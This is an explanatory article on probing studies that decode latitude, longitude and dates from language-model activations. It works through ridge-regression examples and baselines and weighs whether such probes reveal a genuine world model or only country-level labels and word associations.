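# What probing studies reveal about spatial and geographic world models inside language models

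## What is a probe, and what would it mean to find a map inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a passage, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its parameters, usually billions of them, to make the piece that came next more probable. After training on trillions of words, the model can hold a conversation, write a program or answer questions about geography. If it was trained only on text, its training data contained no map images, so anything it encodes about the position of Cairo comes from sources such as travel writing, news reports, encyclopaedia articles and the occasional printed coordinate.

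Researchers look for information inside a network with a probe, a small statistical model that uses the numbers the network computes while processing an input to predict some property of that input, such as whether a word is a noun or how far north a city lies. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted probes to Llama-2, a family of openly available models from Meta, and drew a recognisable map of the world from the predictions. Researchers still disagree about what such a map is evidence of, and much of the disagreement stems from how a probe works.

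### From a place name to a vector

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. Place names tend to be split into several tokens. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) counted the tokens in a large set of place and personal names and found that 97% of them span more than one token in Pythia, a family of open research models, with a median of three.

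Each token enters the network as a vector, a fixed list of numbers from a lookup table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, the vector after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention + MLP.

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In Llama-2, it has 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on model size.

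Most studies represent a whole name by one vector, the activation at its last token. Models of this type process text from left to right, so an early token cannot use information from a later one. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of the Space Needle in Seattle. At "Space", the text could still continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station", and only at "Needle" can the model bring in anything about Seattle. Models combine the tokens in their early layers. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), attention from the second half of a split word to the first half was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%.

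The last token is a convenient place to probe, but its activation does not always contain all the relevant information. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, could regenerate a full name from its last-token activation. The model regenerated 64% of names without the surrounding context and 93% with it. When a probe fails at the last token, the information may therefore still be present at other tokens.

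### Fitting a linear probe

The procedure of Gurnee and Tegmark is standard. They ran each name in a list through the model, 39,585 names in the case of places worldwide, and saved the last-token activation at every layer. For a given layer the activations form a matrix A with one row per place, and the true latitudes and longitudes form a second matrix Y. The probe is a matrix of weights W that turns one into the other, so that AW comes as close as possible to Y on the places set aside for training. Ridge regression finds these weights in a single step:

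W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix. λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without this penalty, a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in the training data. The last step is to apply W to places left out of the fitting.

We can show the arithmetic with an invented example in which each activation is just two numbers. We train the probe on three cities and test it on two. The target is latitude only, in whole degrees.

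| City | Role | Activation | True latitude | Predicted latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riga | training | (2, 1) | 57 | 53 |
| Manila | training | (0, −2) | 15 | 16 |
| Jakarta | training | (−2, 1) | −6 | −3 |
| Cairo | test | (1, 0) | 30 | 36 |
| Lima | test | (−2, 0) | −12 | −6 |

The training latitudes average 22, so Y is (35, −7, −28) after subtracting the mean. AᵀA has 8 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and AᵀY is (126, 21). With λ = 1 the diagonal becomes 9 and 7, so the weights are 126/9 = 14 and 21/7 = 3. For Cairo the probe predicts 22 + 14 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 36, which is six degrees too far north. For Lima it predicts −6, also six degrees too far north.

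The usual score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

The squared test errors sum to 36 + 36 = 72. Cairo and Lima each lie 21 degrees from their mean latitude of 9, so their squared deviations sum to 441 + 441 = 882. R² is therefore 1 − 72/882, or about 0.92. A probe that always predicted the mean would score 0, and one that swapped the two predictions would score about −3.1.

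A probe has to be scored on cities it was not trained on. If λ had been zero, two weights and an average would have fit the three training latitudes exactly, and any other three numbers just as well. Real probes have more data but also far more weights, up to 8,192 for each coordinate in Llama-2. A property is called decodable when a probe can predict it for items outside the training data.

### Word associations and interventions

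Probes are older than current language models. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces it to two studies from 2015, both of which probed static word embeddings. A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, computed from co-occurrence, or how often words appear near one another in a body of text. "Marseille" often appears near "French", "port" and "Mediterranean", and so does "Toulon", so the two get similar vectors. The vector doesn't change with context, so "sharp" has the same one in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit", as Barenholtz points out. For a name of several words, researchers can average the vectors. They can fit a probe to these vectors exactly as they fit one to activations, and its score serves as a baseline, because whatever the probe decodes is available from word associations without any processing by a language model.

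An intervention tests whether information in an activation affects what the model writes. The experimenter changes the activation and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, did this with facts about what belongs to what. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted a "part of France" direction from the activation for "Paris", added a "part of Germany" direction, and checked whether "Germany" became a more likely continuation than "France". Across five subject areas, these edits succeeded 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Random edits of the same size succeeded 0.14% of the time, so the effect depends on the direction of the change rather than on disturbing the model in general.

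### Decodable, used, world model

Writers on the subject often run together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What it means for latitude | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude is decodable | A probe predicts the latitude of unseen places from activations | A high R² on test places, set against suitable baselines |
| The model uses latitude | The latitude information affects the model's output | Interventions that change the output as predicted |
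| The model has a world model | The model computes its outputs through an internal representation of places and their relations | Interventions, together with evidence that the representation is more than a by-product of word associations |

A successful probe shows only that latitude can be decoded, and some of that success may come from what the probe learns in training rather than from the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect by probing ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict those labels, which a probe can do only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the more complex probe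 did almost as well with meaningless labels, its score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a strong argument for keeping probes linear.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that control tasks are unlike natural language because they fix one random label per word, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Control tasks also transfer poorly to geography. They depend on the same words appearing in training and testing, but a coordinate probe is tested on new place names, so memorising a random latitude for Riga does not help it predict one for Cairo.

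A more useful baseline for maps is an untrained network. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe on a model of routes through Manhattan predicted the coordinates of unseen street intersections with an R² of 0.988. On a network of the same design with random parameters, the same kind of probe still explained about half the variance, with an R² of 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. The trained model did much better, but without this comparison, an R² of 0.5 would have looked like evidence of a learned map.

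Even if the baselines are in order and a property really is decodable, the model may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. A probe for tense still scored 82.8% on one of these networks, compared with 82.9% on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the signal came from the word embeddings the networks started with. In a related comparison on the full data, starting from random embeddings cut the score from 82.5% to 61.4%. In an artificial task, the networks even encoded a letter that the researchers had scattered through the input at random.

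These were small networks of an older design. A general language model provides no equally clear example, because almost any fact about a city helps to predict some sentence about it. The experiments show that a network can carry information it doesn't need, but they don't measure how often large language models do so.

According to Belinkov, the underlying difficulty is that a probe is fitted after the model is finished, using only the activations and not the task the model was trained for. Intervention studies have had mixed results. In one that he reviews, using a probe to adjust activations improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement, which suggests that the probe had found something the model used. In another, removing properties that probes decoded well did not necessarily harm the model's predictions much.

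*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found the same split inside a single probe. The study broke down a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, into simpler features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

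A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. When Sakata and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 14B on living organisms, they could decode the right parent category 80% of the time, but their edits changed the model's answer as intended only 12% of the time. The model may still use the category information. Barez and colleagues caution, about experiments that remove information, that a network may hold the same information in several places, so removing it from one can leave the others intact.

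Even evidence that a model uses a representation would not show that it has a world model. A model might use something like latitude to choose between "snow" and "monsoon" but have nothing from which to derive the distance or direction between two cities. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds a requirement that bears directly on geography: the representation should not already be present, in equally simple form, in the data the network received.

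### The dispute

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or more coherent representations that reflect the real world. They judged that their probes favoured the latter, but they called what they had found "basic ingredients" of a world model and stated that being able to decode information from a model does not imply that the model uses it.

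Barenholtz argues instead that a probe can recover coordinates whether or not the model contains anything like a map. Texts about neighbouring places share vocabulary for language, food, weather and institutions. A network trained to exploit such regularities, usually called surface statistics, will give neighbouring places similar activations, and a probe can turn that similarity into coordinates.

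"Superficial" is a loaded word for regularities that may be very rich, and the two positions are closer than they sound. Neither side denies that coordinates are decodable, and both predict that a probe will succeed to some degree. Their predictions differ on harder tests: how well a probe orders towns within one country, what happens when a whole region is missing from its training data, and whether changing the supposed coordinates changes what the model writes.

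## What have probes found about places and dates?

Earlier attempts to read coordinates out of word vectors had mostly used a few hundred well-known cities. Gurnee and Tegmark collected 186,669 names and headlines, divided into three lists of places and three of dated items. They fitted probes at every layer of three Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and six Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion).

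### Six lists of names

The world list contains cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark kept a place only if its English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, as a rough test of whether a model could be expected to know it. The US list adds counties, zip codes and colleges, and covers only the 48 contiguous states. The New York list comes from the city government's register of schools, churches, bridges, housing projects and similar sites. A university can have dozens of entries in that register, so Gurnee and Tegmark kept all the buildings of a complex together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a probe could locate a building correctly because it had trained on the one next door.

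The first date list names people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most 350 from any decade, and the probe predicts the year of death. The second has songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Many titles are generic, so the creator's name comes first, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". All of a creator's works go into either the training set or the test set. The third has *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020, from the desks that report on events.

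### How well the probes did

The table below gives R² on test items for probes 60% of the way through the layers. The last column is a baseline from Garg (2026), *How High Is 0.6?*, that uses no language model. Garg trained decoders on counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name, so the column shows how well decoders do with spelling alone.

| List | Items | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | 70B, nonlinear probe | Spelling only |
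|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.61 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.60 |
| Artworks | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.45 |

The world score is high, but the map behind it is coarse, because R² measures error relative to the spread of the places in the list, and places across the world are widely spread. If the latitudes in a list have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, an R² of 0.91 means a typical error of 20 × √0.09 = 6 degrees, or roughly 670 kilometres. Errors of that size still put most places in the right part of the right continent, but they are too large to distinguish Paris from Frankfurt.

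Garg's decoders, which use only the spelling of names, do surprisingly well on the world list, partly because of how the list was made. About a quarter of the names had a state or province attached, and Gurnee and Tegmark moved it to the front, so that "Dallas County, Iowa" became "Iowa's Dallas County". A decoder can learn where names beginning with "Iowa's" belong from its training data alone. Still, the probe on the 70B model closes 77% of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect one, even though Garg's decoders could be nonlinear, which gave them an advantage. Most of what the probe adds on world and US places must therefore come from the language model.

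Artworks are the strongest case by this measure. For works by creators outside the probe's training data, spelling predicts almost nothing about release dates, but the probe explains 88.5% of the variance. Some of that accuracy may come from recovering when the artist was active rather than when the work was released. A probe that recovered only Queen's active years would still come close to the release date of "Bohemian Rhapsody".

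For New York, by contrast, Garg's 95% interval for the spelling baseline is 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the 70B model's score of 0.359 and is well above the 7B model's 0.219. Garg re-ran the original probe on the 7B model and got 0.218, so the gap is not due to a failure to reproduce it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, and such cues account for a score in the baseline's range.

Gurnee and Tegmark had been more hopeful about New York. They noted that the largest model had its biggest relative lead on this list, and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities. The lead looks smaller when measured by unexplained variance, which falls from the 7B to the 70B model by 46% for artworks, 42% for headlines and only 18% for New York, the smallest drop of the six. Garg notes that larger models may also just make better use of the borough names.

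### Depth, size and linearity

For every list, probe accuracy climbs smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. This fits the findings of other researchers, who trace factual recall to the early and middle layers, usually at the last token of a name. The model seems to retrieve a place's location at the same point as other facts.

Accuracy also rises with model size, and the Llama-2 models do far better than the Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Parameter count cannot explain the gap, since Llama-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B are almost the same size, but the two families differ in more than the amount of training text.

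The nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer of 256 units, gained no more than about 0.02 over the linear ones in any of the 18 combinations of model and list. On the headlines with the 7B model they lost almost 0.1, probably because they overfitted. If the model stored latitude in a nonlinear form that a linear probe could only approximate, the nonlinear probes should have done noticeably better. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable", which is the safer claim.

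Since even a linear probe has thousands of weights, Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to a few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A probe on the top ten has only ten weights per coordinate. The probes needed only a few components to put places in roughly the right order from south to north and from west to east, but R², which also depends on getting the distances right, improved much more slowly as components were added. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that location is among the larger sources of variation in the activations, and that the probe needs its many weights mainly to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees. This is a reasonable inference, but a few directions that separated the continents would also put longitudes in roughly the right order and get the distances wrong.

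### What the model has to be asked

In the basic set-up, the model is given only a name. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried adding a question before the name, such as a request for the place's latitude and longitude, or a hint that the place was in New York. Neither changed the results much. The model apparently represents the location whether or not the text calls for it, which makes sense for a network that has to predict text that could continue in many ways.

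Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected. Writing the names in capitals lowered them less, presumably because capitals break a name into unfamiliar tokens. Only headlines showed a clear improvement. The probe did better on a full stop added at the end than on the last word, so the model may gather a summary of the sentence there.

In a later study, *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) reached a different conclusion about whether adding a question to the prompt helps. They trained probes on 100 of the 1,000 most populous municipalities in France and tested them on the other 900, using models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Asking where the town was, or for its coordinates, consistently gave better probes than using the name alone, and asking for the coordinates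 in French usually worked best.

The two results may be compatible. Decoupes and Guille probed the last layer, where activations are closest to the prediction of the next word, and almost any word could follow "La Rochelle" on its own. Gurnee and Tegmark probed earlier layers. Some French town names, such as "Tours" and "Nice", are also ordinary words, and a question about a town makes clear which meaning is intended.

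### Why kilometres can mislead

An error of 500 kilometres matters more on the east coast of the United States, where it can confuse one city with another, than in much of Siberia, where towns are sparse. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also report proximity error. For a given place, this is the fraction of all places that the probe puts closer to the place's true position than it puts the place itself. A perfect prediction scores 0, and random predictions average 0.5.

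Suppose a probe misplaces both Philadelphia and Yakutsk by 500 kilometres on a test list of 8,000 places. If it puts 400 other places within 500 kilometres of Philadelphia's true position, the proximity error for Philadelphia is 0.05. If it puts only eight that close to Yakutsk's true position, the error for Yakutsk is 0.001. A weakness of this measure is that it depends on which places are on the list. The world list has many more railway stations for the United Kingdom than for any other country, and any that the probe puts near a British village's true position can raise that village's error.

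The proximity error for world places, averaged over countries, was 0.071 for both Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 70B. This average gives Luxembourg as much weight as the United States. R² was higher for the 70B model, so the improvement may have been concentrated in countries with many entries.

Gurnee and Tegmark also used proximity error to test whether the model represents location or time in the same way for different types of item. A probe could succeed by adding up separate directions, such as one for the latitude of cities and another for the latitude of lakes. They therefore trained probes with one type of item missing and tested them on that type. With Llama-2 70B, the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and from 0.173 to 0.203 for US places, and stayed at 0.149 for historical figures. These small changes support a shared representation. Artworks were the exception, as their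 error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still put the missing type in nearly the right order, but shifted in time, because songs, films and books are distributed differently over the decades.

The probes did worse when whole countries were missing from the probes' training data. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that track location or date.

### Dates and places without a trained probe

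Most models people now use are available only through a company's interface, which does not reveal activations. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) partly got around this by using embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for purposes such as search. OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI all sell access to embedding models.

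Their method needs only a few examples. For time, they take pairs of an early and a late text, subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and add up the differences:

d = Σ (late − early)

The result is a direction, d, in the space of vectors. The score of any other text is the cosine of the angle between its vector and d. The scores put the texts in order but don't give their dates. Feuerstein and colleagues compare this order with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

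With three pairs of State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, Voyage AI's voyage-lite-01 reached a τ of 0.79, so about nine in ten pairs of speeches came out in the right order. OpenAI's ada-002 reached 0.59. A speech is easier to date than a name because it mentions the events of its year. In preliminary tests, however, some of the signal remained when the researchers masked years, events and people's names.

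In tests on daily news from May 2020 to October 2025, a direction built from two periods ordered the days between them well but could not be extended to earlier or later days. Directions built from nearby dates also worked better than one for the whole five years. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the vectors reflect a drift in subject matter over a particular period rather than a general axis of time. Similar studies that report finding "time" may need the same caution, since a probe trained on 70 years of songs may also depend on what was typical of those years.

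The test on places used two pairs of extreme locations per axis and Google's text-embedding-004. It gave a τ of 0.795 for longitude and 0.615 for latitude. Some landmarks were badly misplaced, including the Statue of Liberty, which has replicas in many countries and a name made of common words. A trained probe would probably score higher, but four examples provide almost no opportunity to memorise the map, so the order must already be in the vectors.

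### Is longitude a loop?

Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, so Fiji, at about 178 degrees east, and Samoa, at about 172 degrees west, are neighbours on the globe but 350 degrees apart as numbers. A model that represented the Earth faithfully would have to join 180 to −180, for instance by storing longitude θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ).

A linear probe is poorly suited to testing whether a model represents longitude as a circle. If the model does, the probe can only form weighted sums of cos θ and sin θ, where θ is longitude, and every such sum rises over one half of the globe and falls over the other. For places spaced evenly around the globe, the best possible R² would be 6/π², or about 0.61. But longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific, where the lists have few entries, so a probe can treat longitude as a line with little loss of accuracy. A high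 score for longitude is therefore poor evidence for either a circle or a line.

Feuerstein and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took very well-known towns and cities from Gurnee and Tegmark's world list, added the country to each name, and divided the globe into three arcs, each with its own axis. From Manhattan to Budapest, τ was 0.788. From Budapest to Tokyo it was only 0.451, which they attributed to cities lying close together. It was highest, at 0.848, from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan, even though that arc crosses the 180° meridian, where longitude jumps from 180° to −180°.

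The last figure is evidence against a straight line from west to east. On such a line, Los Angeles is further from Tokyo than New York is, and much of the Pacific arc would be in reverse order. But a circle requires a single plane in which the angle follows longitude all the way round, and three separately fitted axes cannot show that such a plane exists. The vector for Los Angeles might be closer to Tokyo's than New York's is simply because of what people write about these cities. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model may be capturing a circular representation, and they are still working on a circular version of the projection.

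### Smaller, older and multilingual models

In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Ruder (2023) found the Llama-2 results attractive but not very surprising, because researchers had already drawn map-like pictures from much older models. He argued that researchers have to compare recent models with their predecessors to know whether the recent ones are any better.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) made that comparison in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, running almost the same world list through a dozen families of models, including the pre-2020 GPT-2 and BERT. Even the smallest models gave a recognisable map, and accuracy rose steadily with size in family after family, with no threshold at which geography appeared. Design also had some effect. BERT-Large, which has 336 million parameters and reads text in both directions, did as well as Pythia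 1B.

Larger models have longer activations, so probes trained on them have more weights and might score better for that reason alone. Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out by concatenating each activation with a copy of itself, which made the scores slightly worse. This is a weak control, because a linear probe gains new directions to use from a wider network's activations but not from a copy.

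Training on many languages did not help. XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, did worse than its counterparts, and the multilingual mGPT did slightly worse than Pythia models of the same size. The test used only names from English Wikipedia, placed in an English question, so it could reveal little of what these models had learned in other languages.

Decoupes and Guille also found that, for French towns, probe accuracy tended to rise with model size from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. They could run the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models only after compressing each parameter from 16 bits to 4, and probes on these compressed models did no better, and sometimes worse, than on uncompressed models with 7 or 14 billion. Compression to 4 bits made the probes less accurate in every model they tried it on, so comparisons between model sizes are hard to interpret unless the parameters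 have the same precision.

### Which places are worst represented

Godey and colleagues mapped the errors of Pythia 1B and found the largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and the smallest around the latitudes of North America and Europe. Larger Pythia models did better on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink much.

Inequality between countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient, grew with model size. The coefficient is 0 if all countries have the same average error and approaches 1 if a few countries account for nearly all of the error. Because it depends only on proportions, it can rise while error falls in every country, provided that error falls by a larger factor where it was already lowest. So "more biased" here does not mean that the model became less accurate for any country.

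To look for a cause, they counted country names in a sample of the Pythia models' training text. The more often a country's name appeared, the smaller the error for places in it, although the correlation was mild and not significant for the smallest model. A place's population made no difference to the error, though the training text names populous countries more often (a correlation of 0.52).

Some of the pattern may come from how error is measured. Godey and colleagues average squared errors in degrees, and a linear probe tends to pull its predictions towards the middle of the map, which increases the errors for Oceania and South America because they are at the edges. Oceania also spans the line where longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees, so a prediction a few kilometres off can count as an error of almost 360 degrees. Neither effect explains the result for South Asia.

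The list of places may also contribute to the uneven accuracy. English Wikipedia and its readers favour English-speaking countries, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, and the list supplies both the probe's training data and its test data. A probe trained on thousands of British and American places and a handful from Bhutan will fit Britain and America better even if the language model represents all three countries equally well. The headline R² is then averaged over a test list with the same skew. Training a probe on equal numbers of places from each country would help to separate the model's gaps from the probe's.

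Tests of what models write avoid the problem because they use no probe. In *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, Stillman and Kruspe (2025) picked 20 random points on land in each of 177 countries and asked four open models which country each point was in. All four were less accurate in Africa than in any other inhabited continent. Llama 3.1 8B, the best of them, named the right country for an average of 13.3 of the 20 points per European country and 3.3 per African country. The unevenness is therefore not only an artefact of Wikipedia lists. All four models were more accurate in Oceania than in Asia, so Oceania's poor results in the probes seem to be at least partly a product of the edge and the seam.

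Across studies, models do poorly on small places and fine distinctions. *GPSBench* (2026), a set of tests on coordinates, found that models answered well at coarse scales and poorly at the level of cities. In one task, models received a city's name and either its exact latitude or its exact longitude, and had to supply the other coordinate. The average model succeeded 8.3% of the time and the best, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, 12.4%, so the models had evidently not memorised a list of city coordinates.

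Newer open models contain little more information about places within cities than Llama-2 did about New York. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B coordinates in Los Angeles and London and asked for descriptions of the surroundings. They scored the answers by similarity to Airbnb hosts' descriptions of the same places. gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B scored lower than a description drawn at random from other listings, and Gemma-4-12B scored slightly higher. The random text was already in the style of an Airbnb listing, which helped its score, so the comparison somewhat understates the models' geographic knowledge. After training on listings from the two cities, all three models scored much higher.

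## Does the model order places on a map, or only sort them by country?

The probe on Llama-2-70B explains 91% of the variance in the coordinates of world places, and a plot of its predictions looks like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that this could happen without any map in the model. A language model very probably encodes which country a place is in, and each country may have its own direction in the activations, nearly perpendicular to the others. A probe could then give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude. It would put every place at the centre of its country, and the layout of the countries would come from the coordinates in the probe's training data.

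### A map made from labels

Suppose a model's activation has only three numbers, which mark whether a place is in Norway, Egypt or South Africa. We train a probe for latitude on one city in each country and test it on a second city in each.

| City | Role | Activation | True latitude | Predicted latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | training | (1, 0, 0) | 60 | 60 |
| Cairo | training | (0, 1, 0) | 30 | 30 |
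| Durban | training | (0, 0, 1) | −30 | −30 |
| Tromsø | test | (1, 0, 0) | 70 | 60 |
| Aswan | test | (0, 1, 0) | 24 | 30 |
| Cape Town | test | (0, 0, 1) | −34 | −30 |

With a negligible penalty on large weights, the probe's weights are 60, 30 and −30. Its R² on the test cities is 1 − 152/5,432, or 0.97, which is better than any Llama-2 model achieved on the real list. Yet these activations don't encode that Norway is north of Egypt. Oslo and Tromsø have identical activations, so no probe could put them in order from south to north.

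If the training data excludes Norway, every training place has a zero in the first position, so the weight for Norway stays at zero and the probe puts both Norwegian cities on the equator. If real activations contained only unrelated country labels, a probe would fail in the same way on any country missing from its training data.

### Leaving out countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six of their lists. They trained a series of probes, each with one country, state, borough, century, decade or year missing, and measured the proximity error on the missing block. They compared it with the error on test items from the same block when the rest of the block was in the training data. These are the results for Llama-2-70B:

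| List | Block left out | Error with block in training data | Error with block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Artworks | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for a missing country more than doubles but stays far below the 0.5 expected from random predictions, so the activations must contain some information that relates one country to another. Model size made little difference to this error, which was 0.170 for the 7B model and 0.156 for the 13B. In New York, the probe did only slightly better than chance on a missing borough. Garg notes that this agrees with how well spelling alone predicts locations on that list.

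Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the probe put each country and state left out of its training data. The centre of the predictions for each place tended to lie in the right direction but not at the right position. They took this as "weak evidence" that the model has learned features for location, and that the probe memorises how to convert those features into degrees.

Their caution is justified, because labels for larger regions could have the same effect. If the invented activations had a fourth number, equal to 1 for any Nordic place, and the training data also included some Swedish towns, the probe would learn a high latitude for "Nordic" and place Oslo well to the north without having seen a Norwegian city. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such features, with boundaries that do not follow countries or decades, could explain their results.

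Leaving out a century hardly affected the error. This is strong evidence against separate, unrelated labels for each century, but a looser sense of period could also explain it. Someone who died in 1402 spent most of their life in the fourteenth century, so the training data still contain many of their contemporaries when the fifteenth century is missing.

### How much the country alone predicts

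Barenholtz measured how well country labels alone could predict coordinates on the same list of world places. About 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude lies between countries. He then built an oracle, a predictor that is given the true country of each test place and outputs the average coordinates of that country's training places. The oracle reached an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the probe on Llama-2-7B.

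The oracle has an unfair advantage because it is given each place's country, which a language model has to work out from the name. Still, it shows that a nearly perfect R² on this list would not require knowing where places lie within their countries. The probe leaves 12% of the variance in latitude unexplained, which is three times the variance within countries. Its typical error in latitude is therefore about 1.7 times a place's typical north-south distance from the middle of its country.

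Barenholtz measured order within countries by subtracting each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates, then correlating what was left. A predictor that uses only the country scores zero on this measure.

| | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| R², latitude / longitude | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Correlation within continents | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.33 |
| Correlation within countries | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.12 |

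If the values are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.35 means that the probe puts two places in the same country in the right north–south order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation within continents is higher, at 0.80, but the probe could get most of that from sorting places by country, since the country oracle reached 0.92 for latitude on the same measure.

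Barenholtz also replaced each of the probe's predictions with the probe's average prediction for all test places in the same country. This removed all the differences the probe had predicted between places in the same country, yet R² for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Those predicted differences were therefore mostly noise.

Newer models make errors that fit this pattern. *GPSBench* gave 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a pair of coordinates and asked which city was there. Depending on the model, the answer was in the right country 59–97% of the time, in the right state or province 26–73% of the time, and the right city only 1–23% of the time. Portland, Oregon, is almost two degrees further north than Toronto, but models also tended to place it south of Toronto, apparently because the United States is south of Canada. The models stopped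 making this kind of error when the prompt included both cities' coordinates.

### Centuries are a different case

The evidence for a timeline looks even weaker for historical people. In Barenholtz's analysis, 99.6% of the variance in year of death lies between centuries, and a predictor given only the correct century reaches an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Llama-2-7B reached 0.78. Its correlation was 0.12 within centuries and 0.02 within decades.

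However, a century is a date with the last two digits removed, whereas a country is a separate fact about a place. Dates spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, compared with roughly 450 years for the dates in this list. Only about (29/450)², or 0.4%, of the variance therefore lies within centuries, whatever a language model has learned. A historian who could date everyone only to the nearest century would have a good timeline but would still score close to zero within centuries.

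The probe's median error is more informative: 95 years on a list covering almost 2,800 years. With an error that size, the probe can separate Dante from Darwin, but it is unlikely to put people who died in the same century in the right order.

### Order within countries, after all

Another of Barenholtz's experiments suggests that the models do encode where places lie within a country. He subtracted from each place's activation the average activation for its country. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations, and the probe's R² fell to 0.01 or less. He then trained a new probe on what remained. Within countries, its predictions for Llama-2-7B correlated with true latitude at 0.55 and with true longitude at 0.53, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 before the subtraction. For Pythia-2.8B, the correlations rose from 0.20 and 0.12 to 0.47 and 0.49.

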